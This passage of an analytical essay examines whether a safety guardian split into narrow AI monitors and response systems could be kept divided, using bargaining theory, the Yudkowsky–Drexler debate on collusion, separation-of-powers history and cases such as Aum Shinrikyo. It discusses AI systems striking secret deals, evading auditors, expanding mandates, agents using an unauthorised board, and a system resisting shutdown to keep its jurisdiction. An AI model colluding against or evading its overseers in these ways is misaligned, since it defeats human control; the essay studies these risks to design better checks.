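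The weights stay fixed only if the parties also share the same beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to splitting the cake, but a robot that looked at the cake and then maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not carry out the bet. In general, an efficient agent gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs have better predicted what the agent observes.

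Different time preferences cause another complication, which could matter if a response system plans over minutes and a monitor plans over years. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that combining such objectives consistently requires rewards that depend on past events as well as the present state. But neither complication prevents the systems from acting as one. A monitor and a screener that disagreed about the next attack could still follow a joint plan that gave more influence to whichever predicted events better.

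Designers can do more about enforcement. Once the monitor has the customer records, it gains 2 points by keeping its inspectors, so a screener that predicts this will refuse the deal. Drexler's conditions for fragile collusion, such as limited communication and systems without memory, make promises harder to arrange and check. People could undo this protection by accident, for example if two agencies signed a data-sharing contract that bound their systems to the trade.

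The systems' objectives also have to extend beyond the current case. A screener that developers score on one order at a time has no reason to make concessions in exchange for help with next month's orders. Even if every condition holds, the weighted sum contains only the objectives the systems started with. The monitor and screener would use their joint powers as one guardian to find training runs and dangerous orders, which is a much narrower aim than the list Goertzel gave his nanny. They would have no direct reason to abolish scarcity, for example.

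### Yudkowsky and Drexler on cooperation

Yudkowsky gave a less formal version of the bargaining argument in a 2022 exchange with Drexler. He argued that if twenty systems much more intelligent than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to think people can make them choose betrayal. Each system could model how the others probably think and cooperate with those likely enough to do the same. People could not join because they cannot model the systems well enough. The systems could cooperate without having similar goals, unless their goals were exact opposites or related in some equally unusual way.

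Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem. He claims that some arrangements of highly capable systems resist collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail do not refute him. He also rejected the picture of twenty minds with preferences to bargain over. He pointed to large language models, which learn to predict text and can simulate agents without having an agent's goals.

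Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector. He also found it plausible that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what those systems would do to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that they could excel at bounded work in engineering, strategic planning and exercises between attacking and defending teams, helping people build strong defences in advance. His answer requires defenders to have a head start, which Wei Dai doubted they would have.

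Yudkowsky would prefer a single system that thinks only about nanotechnology and one application of it. It would not be meant to think about AI design, its programmers or any other minds, and an alarm would shut down the research if it did. He thinks even this design is unlikely to work, but that it is safer than several AI systems that watch one another for deception, because those systems have to think about minds, conflict and deception from the start.

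This preference supports narrow abilities but counts against the critics and auditors that Drexler relies on, and against the response system, which would set off Yudkowsky's alarm as soon as it tried to anticipate an attacker. The ten-system design described earlier makes a secret deal easier to expose by adding three critics and an auditor, but these have to think about deception by other AI systems. If the systems are too weak to predict one another reliably, Drexler seems to have the better argument, and Yudkowsky's concession about weak systems supports it. The added critics and auditor become a more serious risk as they get better at modeling other minds.

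### General ability in a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first emerge without anyone building a general system, in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not general themselves. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and they define AGI as able to perform any task that people routinely perform. In their example, one agent coordinates the writing of a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone.

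Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to encourage such networks, because the best models cost too much for most tasks and businesses often choose cheaper ones. Standard communication protocols would let the agents find and use one another's skills. General ability might accumulate slowly, or arrive suddenly with a better program for distributing tasks. General ability might not need a central coordinator if agents could borrow or buy skills directly.

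People could also be part of the patchwork. If the network sets the objectives and gives people only narrow tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. This weakens the reply that a human coordinator keeps the guardian divided, because an official who merely approves whatever the response system proposes may have become another specialised component.

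The hypothesis concerns large future networks, and three systems that exchange short alerts have a much narrower range of skills than it requires. It becomes more relevant if the systems are allowed to use outside agents. A monitor that could use one agent to read shipping records and another to translate messages would gain abilities its developers had never tested, even though its objective stayed the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a further possibility, in which agents that are already general form groups, such as fully automated corporations, whose motivations may differ from those of their members.

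### A model of improved coordination

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how better coordination could change a group without changing its members. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents that choose independently at the game's mixed equilibrium average 2.5 points each, while pairs that divide the roles average 4.

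The agents develop these roles without anyone assigning them. Each agent carries a record of its past choices. When two agents meet, each receives a noisy signal of how their records differ and uses it to decide whether to go. That choice then changes its record, so small differences can grow into lasting roles.

Roles sustain themselves if a number called the loop gain exceeds 1, and differences fade if it is lower. For one type of game, the loop gain is the product of four factors: how strongly and for how long choices affect the records, how well agents interpret the signals, how well the platform pairs agents and transmits signals, and how strongly convention links records to roles.

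Suppose the four factors are 2, 0.4, 1 and 1, which gives a gain of 0.8. The operator then pairs agents from opposite ends of the ranking instead of at random. At best, this doubles the third factor and raises the gain to 1.6. The agents begin to divide the roles although none has become more capable, so tests of individual agents would miss the change. If the second factor were only 0.2, even the best pairing would leave the gain at 0.8. Puelma Touzel uses the term "cognitive floor" for the minimum ability needed under the best pairing.

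These results come from equations and simulations of a simple game in which agents come to take complementary roles. The connection to the emergence of AGI is Puelma Touzel's interpretation. The model also describes large populations that develop their own roles, whereas a guardian's designers assign the duties at the start. It still gives a reason to worry about changes to the alerts or the routing between the monitor, the screener and the response system, even if each passes its own tests.

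### What researchers have observed

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes experiments with groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. When instructed to think about what other agents might do, they began to complement one another in pursuit of the target. The groups' actual behaviour changed, but the task was a guessing game, and the researchers changed the agents' instructions rather than the connections between them. Puelma Touzel also cites deployed agents that adopted message boards to share strategies and delegate work. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised board in July 2026.

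Coordination is often difficult even when developers want it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of extending one agent's reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI researchers, who have run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, find that training easily leaves the agents working independently instead of dividing the work. It cites an estimate that coordination among agents accounts for less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs.

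A group can also appear more capable than it is because it uses more computation. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) therefore compares groups with independent agents that have the same computing budget. It argues that when every agent sees the whole task, another agent only adds another attempt of the same kind. A guardian's systems each see different information, so connecting them could add more than extra attempts. However, *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites research on groups whose members together held decisive information but failed to retrieve and use it.

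To test a particular guardian, developers could stage the same attacks against its systems when connected and when disconnected, with the same total computing budget, and record anything that only the connected systems could do. They would have to repeat the test whenever someone changed the alerts, routing or outside agents the systems could call, even if the monitor, screener and response system stayed the same.

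## The constitutional view that divided powers must check one another

People who take the constitutional view accept that a guardian's systems will have to be connected, but they care whether one system can stop another. They think dividing power limits it only if each part can resist the others and has a reason to. This old argument about governments raises a difficulty for the narrow proposal, because the less a system has to do with the others, the less useful it is as a check on them.

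### Dividing subjects and dividing powers

The French jurist Montesquieu argued in *On the Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that anyone who holds power tends to abuse it, and that a government must therefore be arranged so that power checks power. In the chapter *Of the Constitution of England*, he distinguished the powers of making laws, carrying out public decisions and judging individual cases. He warned that a monarch or senate that both made and enforced the laws could pass tyrannical laws in order to enforce them tyrannically.

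The narrow proposal divides a guardian by subject rather than by power. Separating compute, DNA orders and attacks is like giving transport and agriculture to different ministries. The response system may still hold all of Montesquieu's powers within its own subject. It would decide what counts as an attack, isolate the network, and judge afterwards whether the isolation was justified. Its narrow subject limits the damage it can do, but a company that loses its network would have nobody else to appeal to.

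In *The Federalist 47* (1788), James Madison argued that Montesquieu allowed the three powers of government to overlap in part, and objected only to the same people holding the whole power of two departments. Madison was defending the proposed United States Constitution against critics who complained that it mixed the powers. He pointed out that in Britain, Montesquieu's model, the king could veto any law but could not make one, and appointed the judges but could not judge a case. Madison then went through the American state constitutions and found none that kept the departments fully separate. Maryland's declared that they should be separate forever, but let the legislature choose the governor and the governor choose the judges.

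### Why Madison did not trust written limits

Most of the states had relied on a constitution to mark the boundaries of each department. Madison, in *The Federalist 48*, called these boundaries "parchment barriers" and thought experience had shown they were weak. Virginia's constitution forbade each department to exercise the others' powers, but the executive and the judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had often decided cases that belonged in the courts and was getting used to directing the executive. If anyone objected, it could turn its decision into a law that bound the other departments. Jefferson argued that the legislature's size was no protection, since 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. By the same reasoning, a guardian is no safer merely because it consists of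 many AI systems.

Pennsylvania went further and created a council of censors to find out whether anyone had broken the constitution. When the council met in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed. The council recorded these violations but had not prevented them. An auditor that may only report, like the one in the ten-system design, would similarly be unable to prevent violations unless somebody with more power acted on its reports.

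Software limits can bind AI systems more tightly than a written constitution binds officials, but they do less to restrain the people in charge of those systems. An official can ignore a constitutional clause, whereas a screener without credentials for the data centres' records cannot read them, however anyone interprets its instructions. But an administrator can issue new credentials in a minute, and neither the monitor nor the screener would object.

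Madison expected most encroachments to come from the legislature, because its powers were the widest and hardest to define and it controlled the other branches' pay. In the guardian, the response system fits this description best. It is fairly easy to tell whether a screener has only compared orders with known pathogens, but much harder to say where "stopping an attack" ends. The response system also controls something the other systems depend on, because it can isolate networks and could isolate theirs.

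Madison's remedy, in *The Federalist 51*, was to give each department "a will of its own" and to give the other departments as little control as possible over its members' appointments and pay. Officeholders would need both the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For example, a judge who enjoys being important will defend the courts' jurisdiction, even without much public spirit. Madison also wanted to divide the legislature, the strongest department, into two houses elected in different ways.

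### Separate tasks or a second system's consent

The simplest design for the guardian only separates tasks. The monitor and the screener send alerts, the response system acts on them, and no system can block another. When the response system misreads two precautionary warnings and closes a biotechnology firm, the monitor's score stays the same and the monitor has no way to stop the closure. If the response system began reading DNA orders itself to catch attackers sooner, the screener would go on screening. This division of labour may keep each system small, but no system in it checks another's growth.

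In the consent design, the response system cannot isolate a network until a second system agrees. The second system can prevent an isolation but cannot order one, which is the kind of partial power Madison defended. It could have saved the biotechnology firm by recognising that the two warnings were not evidence of an attack.

If the designers give this veto to the monitor, it would need a lot of information to judge whether somebody is attacking a hospital's network: the network's traffic records, some understanding of malicious software, and an idea of what happens to patients when the hospital goes offline. It could only guess without these, but acquiring them would give it much of the response system's data and abilities. If developers score the monitor only on the training runs it finds, it gains nothing by refusing a bad request, and under the conditions for bargaining it might trade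 its consent for more data. Scoring its refusals too would give it a second objective.

A better choice would be a fourth system, a reviewer that only judges requests for isolation. The monitor and the screener can then stay as narrow as before. Objectives and powers to act also stay separate, because the reviewer has its own objective and can't start any action. Data and abilities become less separate, because the reviewer needs access to most of the response system's data and must be able to identify ways that system might go wrong. This loss of separation seems justified for a check on an action that can take a hospital offline. A similar reviewer would be harder to justify for the screener, whose decisions can usually wait for a person.

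Madison had doubts about absolute vetoes. He worried that the holder might not use one firmly enough on ordinary occasions and might abuse it treacherously on extraordinary ones. The reviewer could fail in either way.

| Reviewer | Unjustified isolations allowed | Justified isolations blocked | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Refuses 80% of unjustified requests and 2% of justified ones | 10 | 19 | 97.1% |
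| Two such reviewers, independent of each other, who must both agree | 2 | about 38 | about 96% |

A reviewer that approves everything is right 95% of the time, so developers who trained it for overall accuracy would have little reason to prefer one that checks each case. They would have to penalise wrongful isolations more heavily. Adding a second reviewer catches most of the remaining mistakes but doubles the number of real attacks that go unanswered. In rare cases, an attacker who had taken control of a reviewer could veto any defence.

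New York had a weaker kind of veto. According to an editorial note to *The Federalist 47*, the state's Council of Revision, made up of the governor, the chancellor and the judges of the supreme court, had ten days to object to a bill, and the legislature could override the objection by a two-thirds vote of each house. For a guardian, the reviewer might have one minute to object to isolating a network, and two officials from different agencies could overrule it. If the reviewer didn't answer, the isolation could go ahead for at most ten minutes, so an attacker would gain little by only disabling the reviewer. The design would also have to limit repeated requests, or the response system could keep a network offline ten minutes at a time.

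The consent has to be technically necessary, or the response system could act without it. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, describes a mechanism for this, intended for AI agents in business. Ruan's complaint is that existing agents plan, carry out and evaluate their own work. The design gives these jobs to three branches:

- Legislation sets the limits of a mission and records them in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that enforce the agreed rules.
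- Execution performs bounded tasks inside protected hardware that can prove which code it is running.
- Adjudication verifies the work before anyone releases a result or takes an irreversible step, and refers disputes to a separate judicial body.

This is much closer to Montesquieu's division than to a division by subject. In the guardian, officials would write the six-hour limit on isolations, the response system would prepare an isolation, and the network equipment would carry it out only if the adjudicator had approved it. The hardware and contracts can stop the response system from skipping the check, but they cannot make the adjudicator's judgement correct. Ruan cites a benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, in which mixed attacks on AI agents succeeded 84.30% of the time on average. An adjudicator made from similar agents might accept the same false evidence as the system it checks. The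 main demonstration is a design for international financial settlement rather than a trial. It appears in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed and comes from the foundation behind the technology.

### Who has a reason to object

Madison could count on officials to be ambitious, but AI developers would have to build that motive into their systems. A system that valued its jurisdiction and fought to keep it might check the response system very well, but it might also resist officials who wanted to narrow its mandate or shut it down. This is one of the dangers that Drexler's bounded services are meant to avoid. A reviewer that developers score only for judging requests correctly is safer, since it has a reason to examine other systems' conduct and none to preserve itself, but it also has no reason to object when somebody proposes to bypass it.

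So the motive probably has to come from people. Drexler warned that organisations pursue power and resources even when their AI services do not. That tendency is partly useful here, because an agency that wants to keep control of its DNA records will oppose another agency's attempt to take them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly calls for checks among people, the state, businesses and the more powerful AI systems, which it treats as a fourth kind of actor in society. On this approach, hospitals, DNA companies and voters would help restrain the guardian, and its safety would not depend on AI systems restraining one another.

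American experience suggests that holding an office does not always give people a motive to defend it. A member of Congress from the president's party, for example, may gain more from the president's success than from a stronger Congress. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006 that the branches of government check one another mainly when different parties hold them. In a lecture the following year, Pildes treated competition between parties, rather than between branches, as the central dynamic of government, according to The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* gives as examples Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 investigation of domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, in which Democratic Congresses investigated abuses under Republican presidents.

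These are prominent cases chosen to support the argument, and party division may be too simple an explanation. The legal scholar Gregory Elinson replies that opposition majorities have not produced a sustained defence of Congress's powers, and he puts more weight on disagreements within each party. Magill, in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* (2001), doubts that balance between branches has a definite meaning, because each branch consists of people and smaller institutions with different incentives. Both objections make it harder to predict who will resist whom, but they also give reason not to assume that an institution will defend its powers just because it has them.

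Three agencies with three AI systems might provide no check on one another if one minister appoints all their heads and can end their careers. The minister could leave the agencies formally separate or merge them after a failure. It would be better for the reviewer's operator to answer to a court, or to an association of the hospitals and network operators that suffer when the response system makes a mistake. The association would have a strong motive to refuse bad requests, but it might well refuse too many good ones, which is another argument for letting officials overrule the reviewer.

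Katyal (2006), in *Internal Separation of Powers*, assumes that Congress will often fail to act and asks how the executive branch could check itself. His example is the period after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when Congress passed broad laws and left many decisions on detention and military trials to the president. He describes how power can grow by interpretation when a president reads a vague law as granting a new power, the courts defer to that reading, and the president vetoes any attempt to reverse it. A guardian's mandate could grow in the same way if a president decided that "attack" included publishing a dangerous genetic sequence.

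Katyal wants agencies with different missions to have overlapping responsibilities, so that the State and Defense Departments, for example, have to persuade each other. A second agency would review certain decisions, an impartial official would settle disputes, and civil servants would have stronger career protections. The president could still override these checks when speed was essential, but reports to Congress would discourage overrides. In the consent design, an official might overrule the reviewer in seconds but have to explain the decision to the legislature within a week.

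Elena Kagan praised the president's power to overrule agencies, arguing that only a president can make comprehensive and coherent changes to policy. Katyal answers that her argument depends on oversight by Congress, which works best when the other party controls Congress. But the reports to Congress that he proposes are weaker for the same reason. He also says that the existing internal checks withered after 2001 along with the external ones, so he wants a statute to establish internal checks. His case study is good evidence that informal checks can fail in an emergency, but it cannot show that statutory ones would survive.

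### When all the checks depend on human judgement

Officials with strong reasons to object still need to know when to object. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He tests this assumption on a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, such as monitoring existential risks. Lower levels of government would keep all their other powers, and people could suspend or dissolve the authority and would have to reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the authority tries to carry out its mandate. He tries each of six standards on an existing institution before applying it to the authority.

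| Standard | What it requires | Existing example | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | a defensible right to govern | COMPAS, software that may inform criminal sentences but not determine them | structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | openness, answers to overseers, and sanctions | central banks | failure that technical progress might remove |
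| Corrigibility | people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators with six-month terms | unsolved, and might yield to technical progress |
| Non-domination | no uncontrolled power to interfere with people | the European Commission | structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | it acts only where lower levels cannot, within firm limits | national parliaments' objections to European Union laws | structural failure that better design might fix |
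| Resilience | society can cope if it fails | financial regulation after 2008 | structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost identifies four structural failures, in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. He calls them structural because they come from the gap in ability and would persist across implementations. He considers the objection that standards drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn such an authority, and replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a reasonable defence of the standards, but his conclusion still depends heavily on how far he assumes the authority exceeds human understanding.

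His explanation of why checks fail together matters more for a divided guardian. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. One check can be weak while the others work. But if overseers cannot evaluate an AI system's decisions independently, they cannot follow its reasons, assess its answers or contest its decisions effectively. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination then degrade together, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate those decisions. Another check that depends on the same ability would add little, just as extra copies of one model do not make a conspiracy easier to expose.

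Rost also identifies three ways the authority's scope could expand. Legislatures might keep giving it new subjects because it had handled the old ones well, with each step lawful and democratic. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards because it succeeded. Or it might find connections between subjects that make any boundary look arbitrary. He suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes.

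An independent body needs real power, as an example from the European Union illustrates. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object to a draft law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft but may keep it. In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments passed that threshold for the first time. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because governments in the Council did not support it enough. A reviewer that could only advise the response system might have equally little influence in a crisis.

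The analysis so far concerns a single authority. Rost remarks that it would change, particularly for resilience and non-domination, if several superintelligent systems with different objectives checked one another. He later suggests that any workable proposal would need such an arrangement. This supports the constitutional view more than the narrow proposal, because the benefit comes from the mutual checks and his systems are not narrow. However, the checks would not necessarily restore human judgement. If a superintelligent response system and a superintelligent reviewer disagreed, officials would learn that at least one was wrong but might have no way to tell which.

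Narrow abilities could help here because people can understand more of the work. Officials can test a screener on sequences that biologists already know to be dangerous, and they can judge its record without being able to do its job. They could replay old attacks to test the response system and its reviewer, but they would learn less about how either would behave in a new kind of attack.

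## Whether catastrophic threats fit inside narrow mandates

Officials can test a narrow system more easily than a general one, but a narrow system is useful only if threats leave traces in the data it is allowed to monitor. Supporters of separate monitors assume that a dangerous project can be detected in at least one domain, because eventually somebody has to train the model, order the DNA or break into the network. If they are right, one competent monitor per domain is enough. Opponents think a project can leave signs that are too weak to notice in any single domain and must be combined to reveal it.

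### Three weak signs

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence would be if there were a threat than if there were none. Suppose three monitors watch computing, DNA orders and network traffic, and each raises an alarm when its likelihood ratio reaches 100. A group rents an unusual amount of computing power, orders unusual DNA and probes a hospital's network. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 5, so no monitor raises an alarm. If the three signs are independent, their ratios multiply to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which is above the threshold.

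The probability of a threat then depends on how common such threats are. If one organisation in 10,000 is dangerous, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9,999. One sign raises them to 5 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.05%. All three raise them to 125 to 9,999, or about 1.2%. That is one dangerous organisation for about every 80 innocent ones, so the combined alarm might justify an inspection but not cutting off anyone's network.

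The multiplication also fails if innocent organisations tend to show the signs together. Suppose each sign appears in half of dangerous projects and a tenth of innocent organisations, which gives the ratio of 5 to 1. If the signs are independent, all three appear in 12.5% of dangerous projects and 0.1% of innocent organisations. But a growing vaccine company might rent computing power, order viral DNA and hire people to test hospital networks that it shares data with. If 2% of innocent organisations show all three signs for reasons like these, the combined ratio is only about 6 to 1, slightly higher than for one sign. Whoever combines the evidence therefore needs to know how often innocent organisations show the signs together, as well as the ratio for each sign.

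### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that made biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000.

An earlier attack, described in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004), went unrecognised at the time. In late June 1993, residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained of a foul smell from Aum's headquarters, but Aum refused to let local environmental officials inspect the building. On 1 July a mist came from the roof, and the officials received 118 complaints. They collected some of the dark fluid that had settled on the side of the building and refrigerated it. Nobody tested it for bacteria until late 1999, when a laboratory in Arizona found anthrax. Aum had used a harmless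 vaccine strain in far too weak a suspension, and researchers found no human cases.

At the time, the authorities also suspected Aum of abducting former members and critics. The evidence was divided, but combining it might not have alarmed anyone, because an abduction does not suggest anthrax. In an interview published by The Japan Times (2025), Takashi Kakimi, who took charge of the National Police Agency's criminal bureau that September, said the police did not then recognise Aum as dangerous. Environmental officials could have tested their own sample without knowing about the suspected abductions. So this failure looks more like neglect within one mandate, although it is obvious only in hindsight that they should have looked for bacteria.

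The evidence about sarin was much more scattered. In June 1994 Aum released the gas in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Most of the dates below come from *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's book on the case, and from The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025). The Tokyo journalist Schreiber (2026) dates the discovery of the chemical purchases, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) describes the Australian case and the refused entry.

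| Date | Authority | What it knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | Australian authorities | Two Aum members pleaded guilty to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft. |
| July 1994 | Nagano police | An Aum front company had bought ingredients for sarin. |
| July 1994 | Police near Aum's compound in Yamanashi | A strange smell had spread from the area. Aum refused them entry, and they did not pursue it. |
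| August 1994 | Nagano police | The Matsumoto casualties included a judge hearing a lawsuit that involved Aum. |
| About August 1994 | Kanagawa police | An Aum newsletter had mentioned sarin before the Matsumoto attack. |
| Late September 1994 | Kanagawa police | They told the National Police Agency that fumes had killed plants near the compound. |
| 7 October 1994 | National Police Agency | It ordered two forces to collect soil there. |
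| 16 November 1994 | National Police Agency | Its laboratory found traces of sarin in the soil. |
| 15 December 1994 | National Police Agency | Its leaders decided that a search was premature. |
| 28 February 1995 | Tokyo police | Aum abducted a man in Tokyo, which brought them into the case. |
| 17 March 1995 | National and Tokyo police | They effectively set the search for 22 March. |

Divided mandates probably delayed the police by about two months. By August, three forces held evidence that pointed to Aum, but the national agency did not order the soil test until October. The agency had the result 124 days before the attack, and from then on the information was no longer divided.

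Divided jurisdiction mattered again when the police had to act, because only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had jurisdiction, but the Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large search. The police also worried about their officers' safety and thought they lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in two kidnapping cases. Kakimi nevertheless blames their "indecision" and thinks they could have searched sooner. An earlier soil test might only have lengthened the wait for a search, because the February abduction was what brought in the Tokyo police.

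Schreiber quotes the journalist David Kaplan, who blames the police for failing to follow up complaints of kidnapping and murder, and health officials for not checking Aum's clinics and laboratories. But some of this restraint was deliberate. RAND, the American research institute, explains that Japanese law banned preventive police surveillance and strongly protected religious bodies, partly in reaction to persecution under the pre-war military government. The sarin failure therefore came from both causes. Divided mandates delayed the discovery, and hesitation took up much of the time that remained.

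### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Dutch intelligence began to monitor him soon after he started work, because he was asking about technical matters unrelated to his own projects. Yet in late 1974 he received advanced centrifuge designs to translate and had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. The intelligence service might have prevented this by warning the plant.

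The Dutch economics ministry knew by the following year. Ruud Lubbers, then its minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that he had information that Khan was stealing enrichment secrets, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports him saying that in 1975 and again in 1986 the CIA asked the Dutch not to act, because it wanted to learn more about Khan's activities. The Dutch intelligence service, the BVD, also asked his ministry to hold back, according to Rediff (2005). These reports all rely on Lubbers's memory of events up to thirty years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment also describes two American requests, but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

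If Lubbers was right, combining the evidence would have changed little, because the authorities already knew and chose to wait. In that case, the failure was closer to deliberate inaction within one mandate than to a division between mandates. It also illustrates a problem with separate objectives. A monitor scored on what it learns about a network benefits from leaving the network's members free, and the other systems may not have access to its reason for waiting.

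The later sales were harder to see because the network worked in several countries. American agencies shared some of what they knew. A telegram published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, records an American official giving Dutch ministries the name of a Dutch company and a general description of the machines Pakistan seemed to be building. He asked what the Dutch knew about the company's products and its Pakistani contacts. But sharing evidence did not guarantee action. Iran received centrifuge help in 1987, and *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) says that Western agencies suspected Pakistani involvement by the early 1990s but did little to stop it. *Overview*, the introduction to a US commission's report on intelligence, credits the agencies with eventually exposing the network.

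### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* attributes the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, and concludes that he acted alone. Ivins died before any trial, so no court tested that conclusion.

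If it is correct, this is the clearest case of neglect within one mandate. Ivins worked with anthrax for the Army, which controlled his access to it. According to Lawfare, an American legal publication, a court-appointed panel of psychiatric experts concluded that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him. The evidence was somewhat dispersed, since doctors held his medical records and the panel obtained them through a court order. But a better check on the laboratory's own staff might have been enough. The panel did not claim that such a check could identify a future attacker by personality, and the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists.

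The case also complicates the argument for narrow monitors. The danger lay within one domain, but none of the three monitors in the running example covers it. Ivins did not need to order DNA, train a model or attack a network. Each monitor would have found nothing, so combining their findings would not have helped. A fourth narrow system that monitored staff at laboratories holding dangerous pathogens might have helped, if somebody had thought to create it.

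### What each remedy catches and costs

The earlier figures allow a rough comparison of the remedies. Suppose there are 10,000 organisations, one of them dangerous, and that each of the three signs appears independently, with a probability of one half in a dangerous organisation and one tenth in an innocent one. With the original threshold of 100 to 1 and no sharing, the monitors catch nothing.

| Remedy | Chance of catching the dangerous project | Innocent organisations flagged | What the monitors or their owners newly learn |
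|---|---|---|---|
| Each monitor raises an alarm at 5 to 1 | 87.5% | about 2,710 | No new kinds of data, but inspectors visit many more innocent organisations. |
| Referral messages, with an alarm after two reports | 50% | about 280 | The names and ratios of about 2,710 innocent organisations |
| Referral messages, with an alarm after three reports | 12.5% | about 10 | The same names and ratios |
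| Overlapping scopes, with an alarm at 100 to 1 | 12.5% | about 10 | Records from other domains on about 2,710 innocent organisations |
| A body that sees everything, using the same three signs and threshold | 12.5% | about 10 | All three kinds of records on all 10,000 organisations |

Lower thresholds catch the most in this example, and they require no connection between the systems. But if one inspector needs a week for each organisation, checking 2,710 organisations takes about 52 inspectors a year. Officials who find nothing in thousands of inspections may also start to ignore the alarms. Lower thresholds are more practical for the DNA screener than for a system that isolates networks, because DNA orders can usually wait.

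With overlapping scopes, a monitor that finds one sign may check the same organisation in the other two domains. Japan gave its police a similar power after the subway attack. RAND reports that a 1996 revision allowed prefectural police to act outside their borders against organised crime that crossed them. The law as revised to 2007, reproduced by DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the governance of security forces, also obliges the forces to cooperate and lets the head of the national agency assign responsibilities among them. The power to act outside prefectural borders applies only to a particular kind of crime and only as far as necessary. Designers of AI monitors could similarly limit overlap to organisations that have already shown a sign, though the monitors would then need to be able to interpret one another's data.

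A fixed referral message widens the mandate less. It could contain only an organisation's name, a likelihood ratio and a date. Multiplying the ratios requires a coordinator, but this can be a fixed rule. The Kanagawa police's report to the national agency worked much like a referral. The agency ordered soil samples soon afterwards and received the laboratory's result 40 days after the order.

Aum's purchases also show a weakness in such messages. The group bought chemicals through a front company, so a system that matched only names would not have connected the purchases with complaints about Aum's buildings. Making that connection would have required ownership records, and perhaps the names of directors and employees. People misusing AI could also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking requests under several accounts. Detecting more of these disguises requires more data, which makes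 the messages longer and therefore less attractive.

A body that sees everything would have the best chance of noticing a front company or a sign that nobody had thought to list. The table doesn't reflect this advantage, because it uses the same three signs for every remedy. Such a body would also have by far the widest mandate, and pooled records can reveal things about people that no separate record does. It could still hesitate, as the National Police Agency did when it had most of the important evidence about Aum by mid-November 1994 and its leaders decided to wait.

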